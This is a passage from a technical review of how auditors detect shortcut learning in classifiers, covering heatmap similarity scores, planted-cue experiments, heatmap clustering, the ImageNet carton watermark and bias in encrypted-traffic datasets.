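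Guided backpropagation had the best known-signal scores and the worst false-alarm scores on the hand and knee images. Its maps tend to trace whatever is visible in the image, so they include the tag whether or not the model uses it.

### What a similarity score can show

The similarity score was the Structural Similarity Index (SSIM), which engineers devised to judge how much an image has degraded. For two small windows with average brightness m₁ and m₂, variances v₁ and v₂ and covariance c, the usual formula is

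SSIM = (2m₁m₂ + C₁)(2c + C₂) / ((m₁² + m₂² + C₁)(v₁ + v₂ + C₂))

C₁ and C₂ are small constants that prevent division by zero. For images whose pixel values run from 0 to 1, they are normally 0.0001 and 0.0009. The software computes this for windows across the image and averages the results.

If both windows are entirely black, every term except the constants is zero and the score is 1. If the tag covers 2% of a radiograph, the ideal map is black nearly everywhere, and an entirely black heatmap would score above 0.95 against it without marking the tag. A higher known-signal score can therefore come from less noise in the empty part of the map rather than more heat on the tag.

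The scale of the map also affects the score. Two unrelated patches of random noise with the same average and a standard deviation of 0.1 get a score of 0.0009/(0.02 + 0.0009), or about 0.04. If the noise is ten times fainter, the score rises to 0.0009/(0.0002 + 0.0009), or about 0.82, even though the patches are still unrelated.

In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) showed that, in practice, noise can score almost as well as a perfect heatmap. They built artificial heatmaps, some marking exactly what a model used and others containing only noise. On the known-signal measure, the perfect maps scored 1.000 and the noise scored 0.965. On the other two measures, their scores were within 0.01 of each other. Adebayo and colleagues had reported that two random images score almost zero, so the result evidently depends on how the maps are prepared.

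SSIM can show that two maps look alike overall, but not whether they match in the small region that matters or whether a person would notice the difference. This weakens the evidence for both the positive result on the tag and the negative result on false alarms. The blur result is probably more reliable, since the blur covers much of the image and every method scored low.

A more direct test is to check where the map peaks. An exercise in *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) plants a white square of 5 by 5 pixels in the corner of automobile pictures. The resulting classifier was 98.0% accurate on marked test images and 63.0% on clean ones. On marked images, its pixel-level saliency map peaked inside the square 96% of the time, and its Grad-CAM map did so 100% of the time. For a classifier trained without the square, neither map ever peaked there. Even on clean images, the shortcut classifier's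 Grad-CAM map peaked in the empty corner 92% of the time, compared with 56% for the saliency map. A peak in an empty corner would make most auditors suspicious. However, the exercise was small, and its shortcut was about as easy to find as planted shortcuts get, because the square was always in the same place.

### Concepts, training images and 200 people

Adebayo and colleagues also tested two other kinds of explanation. *Concept activation* takes example images of a concept that the auditor chooses, finds the direction in the network's activations that distinguishes them from other images, and measures how sensitive a class score is to movement in that direction. *Training-point ranking* ranks the training images by how much each affected the model's error on a given test image.

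Concept activation detected the tag and the stripe when the researchers supplied them as concepts, but had trouble with the blur even then. When they supplied only legitimate concepts, such as the parts of the hand that a radiologist inspects, the scores did not distinguish spurious models from normal ones. They also tested a version that generates its own concepts by cutting images into segments, but the segmentation isolated the tag in only 25% of the test images and was ineffective for the stripe and blur.

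Training-point ranking worked if the auditor started from a tagged image, because tagged training images then ranked highest. But choosing a tagged image already requires some suspicion of the tag. A common quality check, which measures how many of the top-ranked training images belong to the same class as the test image, misleadingly gave better scores to spurious models, presumably because every tagged training image belonged to the same class.

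The researchers then tested the methods on people. They recruited 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before, and asked them to rate how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for deployment, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). They randomly chose which participants to warn about possible spurious signals. The table shows the median ratings:

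| Explanation shown | Normal model, not warned | Normal model, warned | Spurious model, not warned | Spurious model, warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad heatmaps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept activation | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training-point ranking | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Participants who were not warned did not conclusively reject the spurious models with any of the methods. Among those who were warned, only the concept activation group did, with a median of 2.

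The explanations helped somewhat. Without a warning, people who saw only predictions gave the spurious models a 4, while people who saw any of the explanations gave them a 3, which is a shift from approval to indecision. With training-point ranking, however, ratings of the normal models fell by the same amount. The ratings are also somewhat noisy, since warned participants in the predictions-only group rated the spurious model above the normal one. And the participants were judging dog-breed classifiers, so a radiologist looking at radiographs might do better, or might be more easily reassured by a map that covers the right anatomy.

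### A milder verdict from a trained detector

In reply, Cardozo and colleagues replaced the person with a second classifier, the detector, which receives an explanation and predicts whether it came from a spurious or a clean model. For each planted cue, they trained 100 spurious and 100 clean models from different random starts. They trained the detector on explanations from 70 models of each type and tested it on explanations from the other 30 of each type. The detector's accuracy on the unseen models is the Explainer Divergence Score, and a score of 0.5 means the detector did no better than chance.

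The motivation for this was mathematical. An optimal detector's average error, in bits, equals 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two sets of explanations. This divergence is 0 when two distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. In practice the detectors were rarely close enough to optimal for the error to measure the divergence, so the paper reports accuracy instead.

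The cues were a small square in the corner, a stripe, and faint noise over every pixel. The images were computer-generated shapes from two collections, dSprites and 3dshapes.

| Images | Planted cue | Heatmaps | Training-image ranking | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | Square | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.72 |
| dSprites | Stripe | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| dSprites | Noise | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| 3dshapes | Square | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.60 |
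| 3dshapes | Stripe | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.72 |
| 3dshapes | Noise | 0.99 | 0.70 | 0.57 |

Every score is above 0.5, including those for the noise, which is the closest counterpart to Adebayo and colleagues' blur. Cardozo and colleagues conclude that explanations often contain substantial information about shortcuts in a form that people can't see.

The two papers' findings conflict less than their titles suggest, because the experiments test different things. Adebayo and colleagues test whether a person with one model can notice a shortcut. Cardozo and colleagues test whether explanations differ between models with and without the shortcut, and they train a detector on 140 labelled models to find the difference. Each detector is trained and tested on the same cue, so the shortcut is unknown only in the sense that nobody points to it. An auditor using this method would have to retrain the hospital's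 classifier many times, with and without the right shortcut, and would therefore have to guess the shortcut first.

It is also unclear what the detectors picked up. On 3dshapes, they identified spurious models almost perfectly from heatmaps of clean images in classes unrelated to the cue. On dSprites, even the artificial perfect heatmaps of such images contained nothing that detectors could use. Planting a cue may change something general about a network, such as the overall strength of its gradients, and a detector could learn that without learning where the shortcut is. This would be useful evidence that a shortcut exists, but it wouldn't tell an auditor what to fix.

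### Shortcuts in a small share of the images

The tag marked every image in its class, but a real artefact may appear in only some, and an auditor who looks through a few dozen heatmaps could easily miss it. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (Hinns and Martens, 2025) deals with this by averaging over many images. The method makes a heatmap for each image, uses a segmentation model to outline named parts such as "mane" or "hooves", and computes the average heat in each part. It then ranks the parts within each image and averages each part's rank over all the images in which it appears.

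Grouping by name matters when a cue's position varies. Hinns and Martens contrast their method with Spectral Relevance Analysis, which clusters whole heatmaps. A watermark that could be in any of four corners would probably be split across several clusters because the heat would be in different places. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, found that this kind of clustering had difficulty with complex features and with data in which images that break the correlation are very rare.

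Hinns and Martens tested their tables on photographs of horses and zebras. They put a watermark, with varying text, in a random corner of some of the zebra training images, and trained a series of networks, each with a different share of marked zebras. They measured accuracy on clean test images and on the same images with watermarks. The watermark stood out in the tables once about 15% of the zebras carried it, or about 7.5% of all training images if the classes are the same size. Accuracy hardly differed between the two test sets until the share passed 25%, when the gap was 3.6 points. At the extreme, the network called every marked image a zebra and every clean one a horse, and the gap was 50 points.

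The heatmaps revealed the shortcut earlier than accuracy did, even though the accuracy test used watermarks that a real auditor wouldn't know to add. The networks in the series also serve as controls for one another. If the watermark ranked high just because it is bright and sharp, it would also have ranked high in the networks trained on few or no watermarks.

The weakness of this experiment is that the list of parts already included the shortcut. Hinns and Martens gave the segmentation model 12 part names and replaced "neck" with "watermark" by hand. The result shows that averaging can reveal a weak shortcut if someone has thought to name it. The model can also segment images without a list of names, but it may not treat a watermark as a separate part. A second test used ordinary names on photographs of actions in typical surroundings, such as climbing on rock or fishing on water. The biased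 network gave more weight to the surroundings and less to the person than a network trained on more varied images.

Rarity helps audits that look for unusual predictions. In *Which Modality Decides?*, Hasić, Wang and colleagues (2026) planted a hospital marker in 6% of 2,182 studies that paired a chest radiograph with a written report, always as a sign of "abnormal". For each prediction, their method generates an edited image and report that change the output, and uses these to work out how much of the decision came from the image, the text and the combination of the two. It flags predictions for which that balance is unusual. The flags perfectly separated cases that relied on the marker from the others (AUROC 1.000), and the edits overlapped well with the marker's true position. But if half of the images had the marker, relying on it would be normal for that classifier, and Hasić and colleagues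 acknowledge that their method may miss common shortcuts because they look typical.

### Tracing a cue back to the training images

All these heatmaps describe only the image under test, which is a problem when the classifier fails because the cue is missing, as with a collapsed lung that has no drain. Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, look for the cue in the training images instead.

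Their method has two stages. The first finds the training images that most influenced a prediction. Let g(z) be the gradient of the network's error on image z with respect to all its parameters, that is, the direction in which training on z would push the network. The influence of a training image on a test image is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients:

S = cos(g(training image), g(test image))

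A value near 1 means learning from the training image also improves the prediction on the test image, and a negative value means it makes the prediction worse. The second stage computes how S changes with each pixel of the *training* image, which gives a heatmap of the parts that influenced the prediction.

As a check, Bacha and George kept only the 10% of a training image's pixels that ranked highest, filled in the rest with the average colour, and trained the network for one more step on the result. The error on the test image fell by 0.156, compared with 0.083 when they kept a random 10%. Across 1,000 pairs of images, keeping the highest-ranked pixels worked clearly better than keeping random ones for shares up to 60%.

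Then they planted a red square in the bottom right corner of the sheep pictures in a dataset of sheep and cows, and left the test images unmarked. The network often mistook unmarked sheep for cows. For one of these errors, Grad-CAM highlighted the sheep, which would not have revealed the shortcut to an auditor. The most influential training images were sheep with the red square, and their heatmaps highlighted the square. In the textbook exercise, by contrast, Grad-CAM did peak on the empty corner. One photograph isn't enough to show which result is more typical, and the networks and training also differed, so it would be unwise to count on Grad-CAM to highlight the place where a marker is missing.

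The larger test used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. Bacha and George trained a small network to recognise dogs, ships and automobiles, and varied the share of training dogs marked with a coloured square from 0% to 100% in 17 steps. They also added the square to ships in the test set. As the share of marked dogs rose, the network classified more of the marked ships as dogs, but its accuracy on unmarked dogs held up until nearly all the training dogs had the square. For each ship in a sample of marked ships, they found the ten most harmful training images and kept the 10% of pixels with the most influence. The proportion of those pixels inside the square rose with the network's reliance on the square.

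Marking the ships required knowing the shortcut, but the sheep example started from an error, which an auditor can find with a labelled test set without knowing the shortcut. However, the method needs the training images, which a hospital that buys a finished product usually won't have.

### Can an audit name a cue nobody has suggested?

*Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes, 2026) is the best test so far of whether an audit can work without hints. It used five pairs of sounds that occur together in real recordings, such as applause with laughter and running liquid with female speech. In the biased training sets, the other sound in the pair appeared in every clip of the target sound and in no clip of the other classes.

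Their procedure masks short pieces of each clip to find the moments that drive the output, then silences the rest. Six audio-language models describe what remains, and another language model condenses the descriptions into recurring concepts. The procedure keeps a concept if at least three of the six models agree on it.

Four of the five classifiers learned the shortcut, meaning they did significantly worse without the companion sound. The liquid classifier's recall, for example, fell from 0.85 to 0.58. The procedure identified three of the four shortcuts, as "laughter", "male speech" and "speaking". For the fourth, where birds came with wind, it produced only "continuous sound". The dog classifier did not learn to use the ticking of a clock, and the procedure did not report clocks.

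This result is encouraging because nobody told the language models what to look for, but it comes from only four cases. Three successes out of four are compatible with a true success rate between about 20% and 99%. The lists also contained some errors, such as "explosion" for applause and "sneezing" for a small dog, which an auditor who didn't know the right answer would have to investigate one by one.

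Other planted tests measure how well an audit tracks how much a classifier relies on a shortcut. *Hide and Seek* (2026) planted a shortcut at 11 rates from 0% to 100% in two photograph collections. As classifiers came to depend on the shortcut, the method's scores for the real concepts in the images fell. The correlations between these scores and the change in accuracy were 0.85 and 0.82. A drop in the scores suggests that something has displaced the real evidence, but doesn't show what.

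Planted cues are especially useful for measuring false alarms. They have revealed false alarms in concept activation, one of the few methods that did well in 2022, when it seemed resistant to them in Adebayo and colleagues' tests. In *ICON decomposition*, Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) inserted the outline of a microscope lens into skin photographs and tested various audit methods on a network whose training images contained no such outlines. They varied how often the lens appeared on melanomas in the audit images. Concept activation gave the lens substantial importance throughout. So did linear probes, which are simple models that predict a concept from the network's activations, and their score rose as the lens became more closely associated with melanoma. The network couldn't have learned to use the lens, so these scores reflected correlations in the audit data.

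Their own method divides the variation in a layer's activations among all the supplied concepts and the diagnosis, and assigns shared variation to whichever concept explains most of it. It attributed less than 1% of the variation to the lens in the last two layers of the clean network. Across networks trained with the lens on an increasing proportion of melanomas, up to 90%, the lens's share at the output rose from about 0% to 43%. The method still needs a list of concepts, but it reports how much of the variation none of them explains, and a large remainder may mean the list is incomplete.

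In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) tested whether a better-looking heatmap means a better classifier. They pasted pictures of clothing onto photographic backgrounds and planted one of three shortcuts: a coloured patch, a matching type of background, or a colour cast over the whole image. They trained some networks with a penalty for heatmaps that strayed from the clothing. The penalty moved up to 14 percentage points more of the heat onto the clothing on average, but raised accuracy on images with randomly assigned shortcuts by at most 1.6 points. Training on images that showed only the clothing raised that accuracy by up to 4.8 points, though it worked less well for the colour cast, which also covers the clothing. A developer can therefore train a classifier to produce reassuring heatmaps without much changing how it decides.

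### What a planted cue can prove

An audit method's failure to find a planted cue is stronger evidence about the method than its success. If a method misses a blur that switches the model's answer more than 85% of the time, there is no reason to trust it to find weaker cues of the same kind. Finding a hospital tag shows only that the method can find a visible, compact cue that the model relies on heavily.

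Real shortcuts are often less convenient to study than planted ones. In their 2026 audits of networks trained on faces, birds, radiographs, tissue slides and skin lesions, Achara and colleagues found some shortcuts that appeared in the same place throughout a collection, some that affected only particular groups of images, some specific to single images, and some entangled with the evidence for the right answer. Most of the planted marks described here resemble the first kind. A square in the corner never overlaps the sheep, whereas a chest drain can lie across the edge of the lung. A classifier may also use several shortcuts at once, and auditors may stop after finding the most obvious one.

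How a cue gets into a model can matter as much as the cue itself. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) finds that, in language models deliberately trained to have a hidden quirk, the success of interpretability methods depends strongly on the training procedure used to install the quirk. Nobody has shown that the same holds for image classifiers. But most of the experiments above paste a mark onto finished images, often onto every image of one class, whereas the correlations in a hospital's archive build up over years and have many exceptions. Detection rates from these experiments may therefore not carry over to hospital data.

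Planting a shortcut is still useful for testing a particular audit. A developer who has the training data can add a mark to, say, 5% of one class, retrain the classifier, and run the planned audit on it without telling the auditors what the mark is. If they miss it, a clean report on the real classifier is little evidence that it has no shortcuts. A clean report is stronger evidence if they find it, at least for shortcuts that are about as visible and common as the mark.

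## Audits of existing classifiers

An auditor of a classifier already in use has no planted cue to check findings against. A hot region on a heatmap or an odd feature in the last layer only suggests a shortcut. To confirm it, the auditor has to change the cue in new inputs or run the classifier on data where the cue no longer correlates with the label. Researchers have investigated suspected shortcuts in classifiers of comments, chest radiographs, photographs and network traffic.

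### A toxicity filter with its bias reversed

Wong and colleagues audited two filters that label Wikipedia comments as toxic or not, both built on the language model BERT. Other researchers had already found that one, Toxic-BERT, treats mentions of identity groups as evidence of toxicity. The other, Debiased-BERT, is a version trained to avoid this. Wong and colleagues used the elastic net to give each filter a sparse last layer. Half of their test comments were toxic, so guessing gives 50% accuracy.

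| Filter and label | Original layer | Sparse layer | Original layer, top five features only | Sparse layer, top five features only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic-BERT, "toxic" | 83.3% | 82.5% | 55.4% | 82.3% |
| Toxic-BERT, "insult" | 72.7% | 77.1% | 50.0% | 75.8% |
| Toxic-BERT, "severe toxic" | 71.5% | 67.6% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Debiased-BERT, "toxic" | 91.6% | 87.6% | 50.0% | 78.6% |

For Toxic-BERT's main label, sparsity lowered performance by less than a point, and five features accounted for nearly all of the remaining performance. For "severe toxic", the top five features were useless on their own, so an auditor who read only those would learn very little about the classifier.

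To see what a feature responds to, the researchers used LIME, which removes words from a sentence, records how the feature's activation changes, and fits a linear model that gives each word a weight. They averaged each word's weight over all the sentences containing it and drew the 30 highest-ranked words as a word cloud. In the sparse Toxic-BERT, words for nationalities, religions and sexual identities made up 27% of the word clouds for features that detect toxicity. In the original layer the share was only 7.5%, even across the ten features with the largest weights. Measuring the bias in the original filter had required comments labelled by identity group, but making the word clouds did not.

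In the sparse Debiased-BERT, identity words made up 43% of the word clouds for features that detect *non*-toxicity, and they no longer appeared as evidence of toxicity. The training meant to remove the bias seems to have reversed it, which would let through abuse that mentions a religion.

Wong and colleagues tested this by adding a word to the end of comments that the sparse filter had correctly called toxic. Adding "christianity" changed the prediction to non-toxic 74.4% of the time. This is direct evidence that the filter relies on the word, although the changes in score may be small. In the three examples printed in the paper, the score falls from 0.51 or 0.52 to between 0.45 and 0.49, and the cut-off is 0.5. Adding a neutral word to the same comments would show how much of the effect comes from the reference to religion rather than from adding any word.

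### Does the refitted layer describe the deployed filter?

The sparse layer uses the same features as the deployed one but gives them different weights. For Debiased-BERT the two differ by four points in accuracy, so they must disagree on at least four comments in every hundred. A bias in the sparse filter could therefore come from the refitting.

Wong and colleagues tested the original Debiased-BERT on the same comments with "christianity" added, and it classified 62.2% of them as non-toxic. This is strong evidence that the deployed filter has the problem too, but the figure may be somewhat too high. The researchers had chosen comments that the *sparse* filter classified correctly, and the original may have classified some of them as non-toxic even without the added word.

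The earlier test, in which people predicted a sparse layer's choices better than a dense layer's, used a different kind of model, a photograph classifier trained to withstand small deliberate distortions. People still did better with the sparse layer when the correct photograph did not belong to the class that the features were meant to detect (57% for the sparse layer, 31% for the dense one).

The researchers also tested a sentiment classifier, which is more similar to the toxicity filters. They took a positive sentence, picked a feature that responded to one of its words, and replaced that word with one that pushed the feature the other way. This flipped the prediction 73.1% of the time with the sparse layer and 52.2% of the time with the dense layer.

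The sparse layer is therefore useful for finding possible shortcuts, provided that the auditor then tests them on the deployed model. Failing to find shortcuts in the sparse layer is weak evidence that the model has none, as the earlier two-feature example showed.

### Radiographs from another hospital

Two studies of chest radiographs show what heatmaps can and cannot reveal without outside data. Zech and colleagues (2018) trained networks to detect pneumonia, and their heatmaps highlighted a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image. This was a strong lead, but the token has nothing to do with pneumonia, and the heatmaps could not show why it would help a classifier.

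Comparing hospitals showed why the pneumonia detector generalised badly. According to *Spurious Features Everywhere* (Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues), it had learned to identify the hospital that its training images came from. Knowing the hospital helps predict pneumonia when some hospitals have many more cases than others.

Suppose a collection has 1,000 radiographs from each of two hospitals, with 300 pneumonia cases at the first and 20 at the second. A classifier that recognises the hospital and ignores the lungs will give every radiograph from the first hospital the higher score. Its AUROC is 0.76 on the whole collection, which looks like moderate diagnostic skill, but 0.5 within either hospital. The developer therefore needs to calculate the AUROC separately for each hospital or test the classifier at a third one.

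DeGrave and colleagues (2021) found similar behaviour in networks that detect COVID-19. Developers had often taken radiographs of infected and uninfected patients from different sources, so a network could give the right answer by recognising the source. Heatmaps highlighted lettering near the edges of the images as well as parts of the chest, and performance dropped on radiographs from other hospitals. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues cite this work for the finding that such models perform much worse without cues like hospital tags.

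In both cases the heatmaps highlighted a possible shortcut, but only tests on data from other sources showed how much of the measured accuracy depended on where the images came from.

### Clustering heatmaps

An auditor who looks at heatmaps one at a time may also never reach the ones that reveal a shortcut. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) addressed this in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* by sorting heatmaps automatically. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its examiner's body language, and many researchers use its name for shortcuts.

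Their heatmaps come from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). This method starts with the classifier's output and passes it backwards, layer by layer, dividing each unit's share among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ) Rⱼ

Here zᵢⱼ is what input i contributed to unit j, and Rⱼ is the unit's share of the output. If a unit has a share of 6 and its two inputs contributed 2 and 1, the inputs receive shares of 4 and 2. Each unit passes its whole share back to its inputs, so the pixel scores add up to the output.

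Lapuschkin and colleagues compared a neural network with a Fisher vector classifier, an older design related to bag-of-words models, on PASCAL VOC 2007. Both did well on horses. The neural network's heatmaps covered the horse and rider, but the Fisher vector classifier's often covered the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse photographs have a tag naming their source.

When the researchers cut out the tag, the older classifier's "horse" score fell clearly, while the neural network's hardly changed. Pasting the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the older classifier's output from "car" to "horse".

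Their clustering method, Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), works as follows:

1. Compute an LRP heatmap for every image of a class.
2. Shrink the heatmaps to the same small size.
3. Measure how similar each pair of heatmaps is, and build a network that links similar ones.
4. Compute the eigenvalues of a matrix describing that network. A large jump between successive eigenvalues is a sign of well-separated groups.
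5. Show a person examples from each group.

This produced four groups for the older classifier's horses. One contained horses with riders, and another contained hurdles and other riding equipment. The other two contained the source tag, which was split between upright and wide photographs because SpRAy compares positions.

SpRAy also found a shortcut in the aeroplane class that the researchers had missed when they looked through heatmaps for all 20 of the neural network's classes. One group of aeroplane images had its heat along the borders. The network accepts only square images, so the software pads the others, and the padding around aeroplanes was mostly plain blue. Changing the padding method strongly affected the network's output. Nobody could have found this shortcut by checking the original photographs, because preparing the images created it.

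### From twenty classes to a thousand

ImageNet has 1,000 classes, too many to inspect the eigenvalues of each by eye, so Anders, Weber and colleagues (2019) gave each class a single score in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*. They grouped each class's heatmaps in several ways, measured how far apart the groups were relative to the spread within them, and averaged the results. A high score means the network seems to recognise the class in clearly different ways, one of which may be a shortcut.

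They checked the score by visually inspecting the 20 highest-scoring classes, the 20 lowest and 63 chosen at random for suspicious cues. Among the top 20, the score was a good guide to which classes had such cues. In the other two sets its ranking was essentially random, and a very low score did not guarantee that a class had none.

The high-scoring clusters contained a watermark on garbage trucks, mannequin heads above stoles, and a grey border with a watermark around mountain bikes. The most separable class was "laptop", because many of its images were near-duplicates. For "swimming trunks", the two most distinct clusters were valid pictures of trunks, and the third showed bare male torsos.

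A person has to decide which of these clusters matter, and that isn't always easy. Anders and colleagues count the cutting pattern of jigsaw puzzles as an artefact, but it is arguably a core feature, since it is what makes a picture a jigsaw puzzle.

Heatmap intensity was also an unreliable measure of how much a cue mattered. Adding the garbage-truck watermark to every validation image barely changed accuracy, even though the watermark was strongly highlighted in the heatmaps.

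They also used handwritten digits to measure what clustering misses. They trained ten networks, each with a fifth of the training images of a single digit coloured. Clustering separated the coloured images clearly for six of the digits. The network trained on coloured 8s had learned the shortcut, since it often mistook other coloured digits for 8s, but its clustering score was close to zero.

Searching a network's activations for unusual images, without using heatmaps, can find backdoors but can miss shortcuts in correctly labelled images. Security researchers use this method to find *backdoors*, which attackers create by adding a mark to images of other things and changing their labels to the attacker's chosen class. Anders and colleagues tried such a test on CIFAR-10. It found backdoored images perfectly (AUROC 1.00) but did little better than chance when the same grey patch was on a quarter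 of the genuine aeroplanes. An aeroplane with a patch still produces activations similar to those of other aeroplanes, so it doesn't stand out.

### The watermark on cardboard boxes

The best-known shortcut in ImageNet is a watermark in Chinese characters across the middle of many training photographs of cartons. The watermark gives the name of a carton factory or a person to contact there, so these photographs were probably product pictures from the web.

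Li and colleagues present the Chinese watermark as a new discovery, but heatmap clustering had already found it. They show heatmaps of a ResNet-50 that peak on the watermark, though their main text doesn't explain what made them look. The December 2020 version of Anders and colleagues' paper shows a cluster of "carton" images with heat on the Chinese characters and another watermark, in Latin letters, at the bottom right. *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (2022) credits SpRAy with finding that VGG16, a widely downloaded network, uses the Chinese characters to recognise cartons. It adds that networks probably ignore the text in the corner because standard preprocessing crops it out.

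The watermark went unnoticed for years partly because none of the "carton" images in ImageNet's validation set have it, so heatmaps made only from validation images could not have highlighted it. The ResNet-50's low accuracy on validation cartons, 48% compared with 76% on all images, was a hint, but many classes are hard for other reasons. Anders and colleagues listed the watermark among many other artefacts in a paper mostly about removing them, which probably limited the attention it got.

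Li and colleagues added a measurement of how widely networks rely on the watermark. They put a transparent watermark with different wording, the Chinese word for "shortcut", in the middle of every validation image and tested many networks.

| Network | Accuracy lost on all images (points) | Accuracy gained on cartons (points) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 26.7 | 40 |
| Vision transformer, ViT-B/32 | 8.7 | 34 |
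| CLIP, ViT-L/14, not trained on ImageNet | 4.4 | 12 |
| MAE, ViT-H/14 | 3.5 | 30 |
| Average of all networks tested | 10.7 | 26.7 |

Every network that Li and colleagues tested got better at recognizing cartons when the watermark appeared. CLIP's accuracy rose by 12 points, though this amounts to only six images because each class has 50 validation images. CLIP probably gained because carton pictures in large web collections carry similar watermarks, so training on more data did not remove the correlation.

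The average probability that the ResNet-50 gave to "carton" rose from 0.07% to about 7.6%, which seems too little to explain all of the 26.7-point loss in accuracy. The watermark may have covered part of the object, or other classes may also respond to it.

In *Mark My Words*, Bykov, Müller and Höhne (2023) added random seven-character strings in Chinese, Latin or Hindi script or in digits to 998 ImageNet pictures, then ran 20 networks on the marked and unmarked versions. For each class, they calculated how well its output alone separated the two versions. Latin letters and digits mostly affected classes such as "web site" and "book jacket", where writing is a reasonable cue. Chinese characters had a much stronger effect, including on classes with no connection to text, such as "monitor", "broom", "apron" and "safe". In GoogLeNet, up to 285 of the 1,000 outputs were sensitive to Chinese characters,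 and some classes became less likely when the characters appeared.

Once someone suspects the watermark, this kind of audit is thorough and requires few resources, with no need for heatmaps or a short list of features. But it can't reveal a watermark that no one suspects. Auditors now also use written watermarks as test material. For instance, *SwordBench* (2026) adds words such as "church" to ImageNet photographs to build classifiers with a known confounder.

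### Principal components of a class

Another way to search all of ImageNet is to start from the last layer, as Wong and colleagues did with their sparse ResNet-50. They took pairs of classes that shared a feature, showed people the three images from each class that activated the feature most, and asked what the images had in common and whether that pattern belonged to the object or its surroundings. People found a pattern in 20% more cases with the sparse layer than with the dense one. They judged a smaller share of the sparse layer's patterns spurious, which could mean either that the sparse layer uses fewer shortcuts or that the sparsity penalty hid some of them. Two of the patterns were a chain-link fence for "ballplayer" and water for "snorkel". Editing these into other pictures fooled the sparse classifier, and sometimes the dense one too.

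In 2023, Neuhaus and colleagues replaced individual features with combinations of them. For class k, let φ(x) be the 2,048 last-layer features of image x and wₖ the class's weights. Multiplying them entry by entry gives a list of contributions, ψ(x), whose sum is the class score apart from a constant. The method then applies principal component analysis to the contributions of the class's own training images. This finds the directions v₁, v₂ and so on along which the images differ most, beginning with the one of greatest variance. Each component's share of the score is

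αₗ(x) = (sum of the entries of vₗ) × (distance of ψ(x) from the class average along vₗ)

If a direction's only nonzero entries are 0.6 and 0.8, which sum to 1.4, and an image lies 2 units along it, the component adds 1.4 × 2 = 2.8 to the score. The contributions of all the components add up to the score, apart from a constant that is the same for every image.

For "hummingbird", the second component responded to bird feeders, which were visible in 15% of the training images, and another responded to parts of a feeder, in a further 15%. Looking for variation within a class suits cues like these, which appear in only some of its images. It would miss a cue that contributed equally to every training image of a class, because that contribution would end up in the constant and not in any component.

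To limit the work, Neuhaus and colleagues took the 128 components with the greatest variance in each class and generated a picture for each, starting from plain grey and changing it to raise the component's share of the score. They kept the ten components whose pictures the network assigned to the class most confidently. For each component, a reviewer looked at the generated picture, the five training images with the highest shares, and Grad-CAM maps of all six. The reviewer marked a component as spurious if the generated picture mainly showed something other than the class object, the training images consistently contained it, and the Grad-CAM maps mostly highlighted areas outside the object. The review took about 45 seconds per class, or 13 hours for ImageNet. After a second person checked the results, 322 spurious components in 230 classes remained.

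The method starts from features and uses heatmaps only to help a person interpret them. Thirteen hours is little time for 1,000 classes, but the labelling depends on someone recognising the object in the picture, so it is biased towards cues that have names.

Neuhaus and colleagues audited a network trained to resist small distortions, because generating pictures from an ordinary network produces meaningless noise. To find out whether ordinary networks shared the shortcuts, they searched for real photographs that showed the cue without the object. Four ImageNet classifiers labelled pictures of bird feeders "hummingbird", graffiti "freight car", eucalyptus leaves "koala" and water jets "fireboat". Some of the feeder pictures showed bees, which have their own ImageNet class.

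Neuhaus and colleagues call a spurious feature *harmful* if it can make a classifier predict a class when the object is absent, and the feeder in these photographs meets that definition. Because the researchers searched for photographs with this effect, the examples show that a feeder can be enough to cause the prediction, but not how often this happens. They are still better evidence than a heatmap, and more realistic than images made by pasting a feeder into another picture.

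### Encrypted network traffic

Security software often has to classify encrypted network traffic using only what remains visible, such as addresses, timing and packet sizes. A classifier might identify the app that sent the traffic or the family of malware behind it. Shortcuts are a serious risk here because researchers often record each kind of traffic on particular machines, so a classifier can learn a machine's address instead of the malware's behaviour.

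Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in the Shadows*, look for such cues without examining a classifier at all. Their tool, BiasSeeker, reads every field of every packet and measures how much knowing the field's value reduces uncertainty about the label. This quantity is the mutual information I. A field that takes a different value in almost every packet would score highly by accident, so they use an adjusted version:

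AMI = (I − E[I]) / (max(H(field), H(label)) − E[I])

H is the entropy, a measure of how uncertain a value is, and E[I] is the mutual information expected if the labels were shuffled at random. A score near 0 means the association is about what chance would produce, and the maximum is 1. A person then examines the highest-ranked fields and decides which have no real connection to the class.

Across 19 public datasets, network addresses and port numbers came out near the top for all three kinds of task: identifying VPN traffic, malware and apps. For six of the datasets, the researchers then compared classifiers' accuracy with and without the suspect fields. These are the results for NetMamba, a neural network for traffic:

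| Dataset | All fields | Addresses and ports set to zero | Addresses and ports randomised | Server names set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrossNet2021 (apps) | 94.7% | 92.1% | 91.6% | 92.9% |
| CSTNET-TLS1.3 (apps) | 98.9% | 97.3% | 98.1% | 98.6% |
| ISCXVPN2016 (VPN) | 88.5% | 83.1% | 78.2% | 88.6% |
| SurfsharkVPN (VPN) | 96.2% | 94.1% | 91.6% | 97.8% |
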